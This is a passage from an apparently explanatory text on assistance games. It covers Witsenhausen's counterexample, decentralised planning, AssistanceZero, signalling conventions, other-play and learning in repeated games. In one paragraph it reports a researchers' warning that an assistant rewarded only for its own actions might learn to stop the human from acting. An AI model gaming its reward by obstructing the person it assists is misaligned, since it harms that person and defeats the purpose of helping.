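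Suppose instead that the first controller moves X₀ to 4 whenever it is positive and to −4 whenever it is negative. The average cost of the shift is

$$0.04\left(25+16-40\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\approx 0.363.$$

The second controller now only has to tell 4 from −4, and the noise is almost never large enough to confuse them. Its mistakes add less than 0.011 to the cost, so the total is below 0.3742. The shift is both an action and a signal, like the human's choice of staples or paperclips. If the second controller could also see X₀, it would need no signal and the cost would be zero.

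Witsenhausen's policy used 5 and −5 and had a loss of 0.404. Later researchers used staircases with more steps and sloped the steps slightly. According to *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014), they had reduced the loss to about 0.167. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear policies are best. With a variance of 25, they are best only if the penalty for a shift is at least about 98 times higher than it is here. Below that level, policies made of finitely many polynomial pieces, including the staircases, may come very close to optimal but are never exactly optimal.

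For a longer chain of three controllers, Zhu and Başar found three local minima even among linear policies, one with an objective value of 0.901 and the other two with 0.958. A search that improves the policies in small steps can get stuck at one of the two worse minima.

### Why two sets of observations are harder than one

Witsenhausen's problem is an example of a *decentralised POMDP*, in which several players share a reward but each acts on its own observations. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen in one belief about the state, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that several agents generally have no such summary. Each player's best action depends on what the others have seen and how they will act on it, so a policy may have to respond to a player's whole history.

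The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a four-step policy has to specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations. Each player has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such policies, which makes over a billion pairs. One more step raises the number of pairs to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) that the problem is *NEXP-complete* with two or more players. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and they probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a POMDP.

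The proof encodes a large tiling puzzle as a small planning problem. Each player sees a randomly chosen square of a grid and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together on neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty steps are enough to show both players their squares on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, so a short game can require a tiling of more than a million squares.

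### A coordinator who sees what both players see

Assistance games are decentralised POMDPs in which the robot has no private information and the human's only private information is θ. Nayyar and colleagues provide a way to use this structure by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information the players have in common and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action.

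In the smallest example, two players each see one common bit and one private bit, then choose a bit. A policy specifies a choice for each of the four combinations of bits a player can see, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 policies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the common bit, then gives each player a rule from the private bit to the choice. Each player has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs of rules. The two values of the common bit are separate problems, so the coordinator has to check only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs of rules. This search still finds the best pair of policies, because every pair of policies corresponds to a plan for the coordinator and vice versa. No actual coordinator is needed, since both players see the common bit and can work out the instructions themselves.

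Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this to the assistance game. The coordinator sees the states and both players' past actions, exactly as the robot does. At each step it gives the robot an action, and gives the human a *decision rule* δ that assigns an action to every possible goal. "Two staples if θ is below 0.446, two paperclips if it is above 0.554, otherwise one of each" is a single decision rule. When the human then takes action a_H, the coordinator updates its belief by keeping only the goals for which the rule prescribes that action:

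$$b'(\theta)\propto \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a_H]\;b(\theta).$$

The coordinator chooses the rule, so it knows what every action will mean. This removes the circular dependence between the human's policy and the robot's interpretation.

The resulting problem is a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and the goal θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. In a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history. The robot's belief about θ is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that some optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through the current state and that belief, although the human's action also depends on θ.

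The coordinator pays for this with a very long list of actions. If the human has |A_H| actions, there are |A_H| to the power |Θ| decision rules, and each can go with any of the robot's |A_R| actions:

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A_R|.$$

In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or wait, so each has three actions. With two recipes the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions, with three it has 81, and with four it has 243. If we approximated the paperclip game with 100 values of θ, the human's one turn would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible decision rules.

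### Working out the human's choice one goal at a time

Malik and colleagues observe that the coordinator needs to search only over the robot's plans, not through these rules. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human knows everything she needs to choose her best action, so the coordinator can calculate her choice.

A plan σ for the robot consists of an action a_R now and, for each action a_H the human might take, a follow-up plan v(a_H). Let s stand for the state of the world together with the goal, and let α_σ(s) be the value of following σ from s. The planner works backward from the last step, so it already knows the values of all the follow-up plans when it evaluates σ. It can therefore calculate what each of the human's actions would be worth to her:

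$$Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a_H,a_R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

A rational human takes the action with the highest value, which gives the *modified Bellman update*:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a_H}Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma).$$

R(s) is the immediate reward. At the start, the planner picks the plan with the highest average α_σ(s) over the robot's belief.

The planner does less computation because it takes the maximum separately for each goal. For a fixed robot plan, the human's action when she wants soup doesn't affect the pair's reward when she wants a sandwich, so the best decision rule picks the best action for each goal. With four recipes and three actions, the planner compares 4 × 3 = 12 values instead of 81 rules.

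In the cooking example, the cook adds bread or tomatoes before the robot finishes the dish, and the robot is 75% sure she wants soup. One plan is for the robot to make soup whatever she adds. This is worth 1 if she wants soup and 0 if she wants a sandwich, so its average value is 0.75. Another plan is for the robot to make a sandwich if she adds bread and soup if she adds tomatoes. She then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and bread if she wants a sandwich, because the other ingredient would get her the wrong dish, which is worth 0. This plan is worth 1 whichever dish she wants, so the planner chooses it. The calculation therefore produces her signalling without a separate model of teaching.

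Alternating best responses can stop at a poor equilibrium because it tests each new policy against the other player's old one. The modified update evaluates each robot plan against the human's best response to that plan, so the best plan it finds and the human's response to it form an optimal pair. We solved the paperclip game the same way, by finding the human's best response to each of the robot's 27 policies.

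The same calculation works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her choices depend on the values Q_H. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her probable actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid Q_H)\,Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma).$$

The proof of optimality assumes a rational human, and the result may not hold for one who errs. To save time, the planner discards any follow-up plan that is worse than the alternatives at every belief, but such a plan can be useful when the human errs. Suppose the right action is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0.5. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, she earns 0.96 on average. If the robot commits to a follow-up that makes the wrong action worth 0, she chooses the right action more often and earns 0.99 on average.

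### From exact solutions to approximate ones

In 2018 Malik and colleagues timed both methods on the kitchen with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Robot's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | 3 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
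| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The computer had 16 GB of memory, but a faster one would not have helped the standard method for long, because the number of plans grows quickly with the number of recipes. Each plan needs a follow-up for each of the human's three actions, so there are 27⁴, or about 530,000, two-turn plans with two recipes and 43 million with three. The robot alone has 3⁴ = 81 two-turn plans, regardless of the number of recipes.

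Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods because it gives the robot more possible actions. With three ingredients, the standard method ran for two hours without finishing, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the modified update into two approximate planners, and both approximations affect how much the robot appears to gain from information.

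*Point-based value iteration* finds good plans only for a sample of beliefs. If the sample contains nothing close to the belief that an informative action would produce, the planner may have no good follow-up and so undervalue the action. Adding more beliefs to the sample reduces the error. With five ingredients and an hour of computing, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025.

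*POMCP*, the other planner, simulates many possible futures and builds a search tree from them. In the modified version, the tree stores a separate estimate of the value of each human action under each goal. Beyond the edge of the tree, both players act at random and ignore what the robot has learned, so a short search undervalues information whose benefits come late. The estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version earned 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 for the standard version.

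The shortcut based on Q^O fails differently, because it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the current step. A robot that expects to learn the goal a moment later, whatever it does, has no reason to give up reward now for information about it.

### AssistanceZero

Even the modified update has to consider every goal in turn, which is impossible for a task like building a house. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, a human and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the human can see. The goal is a complete arrangement of blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten possible contents for each cell. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

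Laidlaw and colleagues make the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human and looking for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for the optimal pair. This reduces the problem to a single-agent POMDP. The result depends on the human model, so they compared eight, using recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as assistant. The table shows four of the models. Lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probability to what people did when building alone.

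| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 3 min | After 20 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far faster than people do and predict them badly. Pure imitation predicts people best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind in building. The model that combines imitation with planning comes close to people in both its building speed and the actions it predicts, and assistants trained with it also worked best with the other human models.

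An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, contributed 0% of the house. Early in training it didn't know the goal, so most blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions, along with other adjustments, raised its share to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it can take the actions itself. It would then also lose its main source of information about the goal.

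AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. From the history of the game, the network produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the expected future reward, the probable contents of each square in the finished house, and the human's probable next action. The search uses the last two to simulate what might happen. Working with an imitation model of the human on houses it hadn't seen in training, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory contributed nothing measurable, as we would expect if the assistant has to form a belief about the goal from what it has seen.

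When the piKL model played the human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, compared with 3% for an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player. In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Some were impressed that AssistanceZero broke the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. The imitating assistant is a fairly weak baseline because it learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, and the comparison didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings.

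AssistanceZero keeps part of the incentive to gather information. Each human action in the simulated future changes the predicted house, so the search can favour a move that lets the human show more of her plan first. But the human model doesn't adapt to a new assistant policy, so the two can't develop signals for each other. In the terms used earlier, the method allows for the gain from watching but not the whole gain from visibility. The formal model also restricts the human's policy to depend only on the state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this, but in that earlier result the optimal human's policy also depends on the robot's belief, which she needs to know to tell what the robot still has to learn. In practice, human models with memory predicted people better, and they can learn some of the teaching that people did in the recorded sessions.

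Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language-model assistants this way. The actions would be chat messages, and the goal would be a task description that only the user sees. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to give single responses that raters like and so discourages it from asking questions. An assistant rewarded for the outcome of a whole conversation would benefit from asking a question that clarified the task. How often it learned to ask would depend on the simulated user. If that user answered every question patiently and the judge looked only at the result, the assistant would have little reason to limit its questions and might ask far more than a real person would tolerate.

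## Why there are several equilibria, and how the players come to share one

A planner can find the best pair of policies, but the human and the robot get its full value only if both follow it. When a game has several equilibria, each player may prepare for a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

### Signals that mean nothing by themselves

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. This is an assistance game with the human as sender and the robot as receiver, in which the human's action affects the reward only through what the robot does next.

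In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human wants either a red object or a blue one, and she can press a red button or a blue one. Each button could mean the object of its own color, which seems natural, or the object of the other color, which works just as well. If she expects the robot to fetch the blue object when she presses red, she should press red when she wants blue, and the robot should then fetch the blue object. With ten objects and ten buttons, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, equally good pairings.

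Some equilibria convey less information than others. Suppose there are three objects and three buttons, in red, blue and green, and the human is equally likely to want each object.

| Type of equilibrium | What she presses | What the robot fetches | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| separating | a different button for each object | the object that the button stands for | 1 |
| partly pooling | red for the red or blue object, green for the green one | red after the red button, green after the other two | 2/3 |
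| uninformative | red, whatever she wants | the red object, whatever she presses | 1/3 |

In a *separating* equilibrium, the human takes a different action for each goal, so the robot learns the goal. In a *partly pooling* one, some goals lead to the same action, but the robot still learns something. In an *uninformative* one, she behaves the same way for every goal. The optimal pair in the paperclip game is partly pooling, because she has only three actions for all the values of θ.

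In the partly pooling case, the human never presses the blue button. If she alone changed and pressed it for the blue object, the robot would fetch the green one. If the robot alone changed and fetched the blue object in response to that button, nothing would change, because she would still never press it. They could improve only by changing together. The uninformative equilibrium persists for the same reason. If the robot ignores the buttons, the human has no reason to press one rather than another, and if she presses the same one every time, the robot has no reason to pay attention.

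That argument relies on the buttons having no direct effect on the payoffs. In the paperclip game, if the robot always makes the mixed batch, the human still makes her favourite pair. Her choice reveals which half of its range θ lies in, so the robot would gain by responding to it, and always making the mixed batch is therefore not part of an equilibrium.

With the upgraded robot, which can make 70 of each item, knowing only whether θ is above or below 1/2 is worth nothing. If the human makes her favourite pair and the robot makes (70, 70) whatever she does, neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. They earn 71.5 on average. They would earn 75.79 if she made two of a kind only when θ was below 21/92 or above 71/92, and the robot then specialised in the same item.

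Even with the original robot, the human may reveal nothing if the robot penalises her for making her favourite pair. Suppose it flips a coin between the two specialised batches whenever she makes two of a kind. Its output is then worth 45 on average whatever θ is, so she always makes one of each and gets the mixed batch. The robot loses nothing by this policy because she never makes two of a kind. This equilibrium is worth 51, less than the 51.5 the two players get when the robot can't see her.

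### When two paperclips mean "I want staples"

The paperclip game also has a reversed convention. Suppose the robot makes the staples batch after two paperclips, the paperclips batch after two staples, and the mixed batch after one of each. The human's options are then worth

$$\underbrace{2\theta+90(1-\theta)}_{\text{two paperclips}}=90-88\theta,\qquad \underbrace{1+50}_{\text{one of each}}=51,\qquad \underbrace{2(1-\theta)+90\theta}_{\text{two staples}}=2+88\theta.$$

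Her best response is to make two paperclips when θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), one paperclip and one staple when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88 (about 0.557), and two staples when θ is above 49/88. At each threshold, she is indifferent between the choices on either side.

With the human's policy fixed, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 39/88 after two paperclips. Its mean is then 39/176, or about 0.22, which is below 4/9, so the staples batch is best. After one of each, the mean is 1/2 and the mixed batch is best. After two staples, the mean is about 0.78, which is above 5/9, so the paperclips batch is best. Neither player gains by deviating alone.

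The value of the human's best option falls from 90 to 51 over the lowest range of θ and rises from 51 to 90 over the highest, so the average total is

$$2\times\frac{39}{88}\times\frac{90+51}{2}+\frac{10}{88}\times 51\approx 68.28.$$

The optimal pair earns 69.27. The robot's batch is worth about 67.78 under either convention, so nearly all of the difference comes from the human's own two items. Under the worse convention, these are worth 0.51 instead of 1.49 because she keeps making the kind she doesn't want.

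In fact, all six ways of matching her three actions to the three batches are equilibria:

| Batch after two staples | After one of each | After two paperclips | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| staples | mixed | paperclips | 69.27 |
| mixed | staples | paperclips | 69.03 |
| staples | paperclips | mixed | 69.03 |
| mixed | paperclips | staples | 68.53 |
| paperclips | staples | mixed | 68.53 |
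| paperclips | mixed | staples | 68.28 |

The best and worst conventions differ by less than 1, but the players lose far more if they follow different conventions. If the human follows the optimal convention while the robot follows the reversed one, they earn only 24.80 on average, which is less than they would earn if the robot ignored her. A robot that is unsure which of these two conventions she is using should respond in the ordinary way only if it gives the reversed one a probability below about 0.4. If that probability is near 1/2, the robot should make the mixed batch whatever she does.

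### Choosing a convention without discussing it

People often coordinate on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. His best-known example is two friends who have lost each other in New York City and have to guess where to meet. Lazarski and Fisac mention noon as a default time for a meeting. Matching the colours of buttons and objects is a similar solution. The colours don't affect the reward, and they help only because both players notice them and expect each other to. Fisac and colleagues expect robots to need some grasp of focal points to work well with people.

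When the human's actions affect the reward, the players can start from what she would do alone, as Lazarski and Fisac do in their block game. In the paperclip game, one round of best responses from that starting point leads to the optimal pair, so the players never reach the reversed convention. But this approach doesn't work in the button game, because someone working alone has no reason to press any button.

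*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) looks for policies that work with a stranger even when the players share no labels. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers without consulting, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by *self-play*, with a copy of itself as its partner, settles on one of the nine. Another agent trained separately will probably settle on a different one. If players can't tell the nine apart, picking among them succeeds one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one they can both single out, so they should pull it and get 0.9.

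Their method, *other-play*, trains each agent with partners whose labels have been shuffled:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=E_{\varphi}\left[J(\pi_1,\varphi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where φ is a random relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged. A policy scores well only if it doesn't depend on arbitrary labels.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours during training raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict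 which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

They also tried reasoning in levels, where each agent responds to a simpler model of its partner. With up to five levels, agents from separate runs averaged at most about 2.5 points when paired. So this kind of reasoning may succeed in the block game largely because it starts from a human whose behaviour already gives some information about her goal.

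In a small follow-up test, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed, so a bot can coordinate well with other bots and still confuse people.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extend other-play to players with different actions, so it can be applied to a human and a robot. One relabelling, which swaps paperclips with staples and θ with 1 − θ, leaves the paperclip game unchanged. The optimal pair is the same after the swap, so it keeps its full value of 69.27 and other-play selects it. The swap turns each of the two pairs worth 69.03 into the other, so players who aimed for one of them could end up mismatched. In the button game, swapping the two buttons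 leaves the rewards unchanged, so every pairing succeeds only half the time under other-play. To do better, the players need either the colours or some experience with each other.

But experience can create new ties. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players earn 1 for pulling the same lever and lose 1 for pulling different ones. The levers have no labels, so the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan earns a total of 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and other-play rates them equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, their average total is −0.5.

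A shared tie-breaking rule solves this, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal in their formal version of the problem. They still consider the solution unsatisfactory, because the problem was meant to exclude arbitrary rules agreed in advance. They would rather let designers share only general ideas, such as a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating. They concede that it is hard to separate general ideas from implementation details.

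### Why one player should hold still

Suppose the human and the robot play the two-button game repeatedly and see after each round whether they succeeded. If they begin with opposite conventions, they fail the first round. If both then switch conventions, they are still mismatched, and they will keep failing as long as both keep switching. If the human keeps her convention and only the robot switches, they succeed from the second round on.

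Ananthakrishnan and colleagues developed this division of labour into the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. Their paper appeared in July 2026. Before play begins, nature fixes a sequence of T goals. In each round:

1. The human sees the current goal and acts.
2. The robot sees her action, though not the goal, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see how large it is.

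The last step differs from the original assistance game, where the robot's policy couldn't depend on past rewards. Here the robot needs past rewards, because they are its only evidence about whether it understood the human. It sees only the reward for the response it chose, while the human knows the goal and can also work out what every other pair of actions would have earned.

They measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the players earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed policy pair would have earned on the same goals:

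$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta^{(t)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_R^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Regret is measured against the best shared convention, not against a robot that knows θ. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

### The robot's policy as a menu

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first consider a single planner who picks both policies. With N goals, M_H human actions and M_R robot actions, there are M_H^N human policies and M_R^(M_H) robot policies. The planner can avoid searching over human policies by assuming the human chooses the best response to each robot policy, as Malik and colleagues did. But the number of robot policies still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

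It helps to think of a robot policy as a menu. Each entry pairs a human action with the robot's response, and no human action may appear twice. For a goal θ, a menu S is worth as much as its best entry:

$$V_\theta(S)=\max_{(a_H,a_R)\in S}r(a_H,a_R;\theta).$$

This function is *submodular*, which means that a new entry adds less to a menu than to any smaller menu contained in it. In the paperclip game, the entry "one of each, then the mixed batch" is worth 51 by itself. Adding it to a menu that contains only "two staples, then the staples batch" raises the average total by 14.14, from 46 to 60.14. If the menu also contains "two paperclips, then the paperclips batch", the total is already 69.00 and the entry adds only 0.27.

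Efficient methods exist for maximising submodular functions under a rule like "one response per human action", but they give up some of the value. The algorithm works with fractional menus, which may include half of one entry and a third of another, and then rounds them at random to real ones. Suppose a goal has k perfect entries under k different human actions, and the fractional menu includes 1/k of each. On paper, the goal is fully covered. If the algorithm rounds each entry independently, the chance that at least one survives is

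$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k,$$

which is 0.75 for k = 2 and falls toward 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, as k grows. The guarantee therefore uses α = 1 − 1/e.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every game unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever giving a false "yes", though it may sometimes miss a true one. Most computer scientists believe RP is smaller than NP.

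The proof turns a covering problem into an assistance game. Suppose the robot can set out any one of many trays of ingredients, each suitable for certain dishes, and the human has k buttons. The pair earns 1 if the tray suits the dish she wants. Choosing the best meanings for the buttons amounts to choosing k trays that together suit as many dishes as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where k sets can cover everything from cases where they can cover barely more than 63.2%. A fast learner with a guarantee better than 63.2% could make this distinction after practising on randomly drawn dishes.

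The factor is a worst-case bound, and it is weak for small games. In the paperclip game, 63.2% of 69.27 is 43.8, which is less than the players earn under any convention in the table, and less than the 51.5 they earn when the robot can't see the human. But the robot has only 27 policies in this game, so the planner could compare them all instead of approximating.

### From one planner to two learners

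To separate the players again, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner's algorithm herself, which she can do because it needs only the past goals. She plays her half of each policy pair it produces. The robot doesn't know the other half and has to learn it from rewards. If she changes policy at most S times, except with some small probability δ, then

$$R_T^{\alpha}\;\le\;R_{\text{planner}}^{\alpha}+R_{\text{track}}(S)+\delta T.$$

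The first term is the regret of the planner's own choices. The second is the robot's *tracking regret*, which compares the robot with one that always gives the right response to her current policy. Each time she changes policy, some of the robot's experience becomes out of date, so she should change policy rarely and the robot should adapt quickly.

The planner keeps her policy stable by using an optimisation method that usually keeps its current solution, and by reusing the same random numbers to round every menu. She therefore changes policy only about √T times, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The robot runs a separate learner for each human action. When she makes two staples, only the "two staples" learner picks a response and updates. Standard learners have a tracking regret of about √(TS), which is about T^(3/4) in total when S is near √T. The robot needs no knowledge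 of the game beyond its own actions and the rewards it receives.

The players can lower their regret over T rounds to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, by agreeing beforehand on a random string of human actions and a code for robot policies. Whenever the human changes policy, she plays the string as an alert and then sends the code for the robot's new policy. In a game with three actions each and 10,000 rounds, the string takes 17 actions and the code takes 3 more, enough to identify one of 27 policies. She gives up reward for those 20 rounds, but the robot no longer has to experiment. Without this preparation, the players need 16 times as many rounds to halve their average regret, compared with 4 times as many with it.

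The faster rate requires the players to already share a code, which is part of what they were supposed to learn. It is an open question whether they could match that rate without one. The slower rate needs no code, but its bound also grows with the number of actions. If each player has three actions and the bound's unspecified constant is set to 1, the bound is uninformative until the players have completed more than a billion rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how fast the players would learn in practice.

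The guarantee covers one-step rounds, not long tasks with a single goal, and it assumes that the human follows her algorithm. If she changed her habits after every misunderstanding, what the robot was trying to learn would keep changing. The guarantee also assumes that the goals don't depend on what the players did in earlier rounds. Suppose there are three objects and two buttons, and an adversary picks each goal after studying all the previous rounds. If the players randomise independently, there is always an object that the robot will fetch correctly with probability at most 1/2, and the adversary picks that object every time. In hindsight, a fixed convention that gave up on the least requested object would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds, so the players lose at least 1/6 per round by comparison, however long they play. Even a user who isn't adversarial would fall outside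 the guarantee if she tired of staples because the robot kept making them.

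## How the robot draws information out of the human

Instead of waiting for the human to volunteer information, the robot can ask her a question, act so that her reaction reveals her goal, or leave a decision to her. Each can use up time or effort that would otherwise go into the task, so the robot has to weigh that loss against how much the information would improve its later actions.

### What a question is worth

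Suppose the robot in the paperclip game can ask the human for the exact value of θ before it makes its batch. Her answer is worth less the more the robot has already learned from her actions:

| What the robot has seen | Value of her answer |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 17.78 |
| an expert demonstration | 0.28 |
| her action in the optimal pair | 0.0001 |

Questions and informative actions are substitutes here. Alone, an expert demonstration is worth 17.50 to the robot and an answer is worth 17.78, but the two together are worth only 17.78.

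The first row is misleading if the human is about to act, because it assumes that the robot would otherwise learn nothing. If she is going to play her part in the optimal pair, an answer beforehand adds only 0.006 to the total, which is the gain from telling. If asking a question subtracts 1 from the total, a robot that ignores what it will learn from her action will ask anyway, and the total will be 0.994 lower than if it had not asked.

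The human can make the same mistake about the robot. Suppose she makes nothing herself, and either player can start a conversation about θ at a cost of 10 to the shared reward. If the robot expects her to stay silent, it should ask, because the answer is worth 17.78. If she expects the robot not to ask, she should tell it θ whenever this would improve its batch by more than 10, which is when θ is below 1/3 or above 2/3. This is what they gain on average, after costs, if they decide at the same time:

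| | She waits for a question | She speaks up when it is worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot doesn't ask | 0 | 10.00 |
| Robot asks | 7.78 | 1.11 |

If each player assumes the other will say nothing, they often pay twice for the same information and keep only 1.11. If each relies on the other to speak, they gain nothing.

Because the reward is shared, communicating lowers it for both players, whichever of them starts. The player who can better judge whether a conversation is worthwhile should therefore start it. In this example that is the human, because she knows θ and can stay quiet when the robot would make the mixed batch anyway or would gain little by switching. The robot doesn't know θ, so it must either always ask or never ask, and it does better to let her speak first. If she says nothing, it can infer that θ is in the middle third, and a question is then worth only 3.33.

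The human's advantage is even larger after an expert demonstration. An answer is worth at most 0.28 to the robot, because in most cases it is already making the right batch. But if θ is just below 1/2, the robot is about to make staples worth 45 when it could make a mixed batch worth 50. The human knows this, so it would be worth almost 5 for her to tell the robot.

When the human doesn't know what the robot knows, it can take less effort for the robot to ask for information than for her to volunteer it. Suppose the robot needs the information with probability q, asking takes effort a, and telling takes effort v. If she always volunteers the information, the effort is v. If the robot asks only when it needs to, the average effort is q(a + v). With q = 1/2, asking takes less effort on average whenever a is less than v.

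### Questions that nobody programmed

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) simulated this situation in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* and found that an assistant learned to seek information from its partner. They trained two neural networks together, an assistant and a "principal" that stands in for the human. The principal is told which of two kinds of object to collect. The pair gets a reward of 1 for each correct object and −1 for each wrong one. The two networks can communicate only by moving around a grid, and they get no reward for communicating.

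In the experiment where questions emerged, each player could see only the neighbouring cells, and every move by the principal lowered the pair's score by 0.1. In half of the tasks, the assistant already knew which kind of object to collect. The principal couldn't tell whether the assistant knew, so it had little reason to volunteer the information. When the assistant didn't know, it asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward it only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant's moves carried no penalty, so the pair lost less by having the assistant ask when it needed to than by having the principal tell it every time.

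The players behaved differently in other versions of the task. When both could see the whole grid and the principal could move freely, the pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal working alone and 4.9 when the assistant could see the goal. When each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, the principal did very little, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The assistant sometimes worked out the goal from the principal staying still. When the players could see only one cell away, the assistant followed the principal until the principal did something that revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects by itself.

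Woodward and colleagues also paired ten trained assistants with ten people who didn't know the research. The people averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistant went after the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. Without those games, the average was 4.7, about the same as when the assistants played with the principals they had trained with. So the assistants worked well with people when they pursued the right goal, but some had learned conventions that people didn't follow. In one experiment, for example, each trained pair tended to make the same first move every time, but the direction varied from pair to pair.

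Shah and colleagues (2020) consider this kind of behaviour an advantage of assistance games over methods that learn a reward first and act later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument that teaching and active learning can emerge without separate rules, because a single policy both learns about the reward and controls the robot. A robot that finishes learning before it acts can't put off a question until the answer matters.

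### Which question to ask

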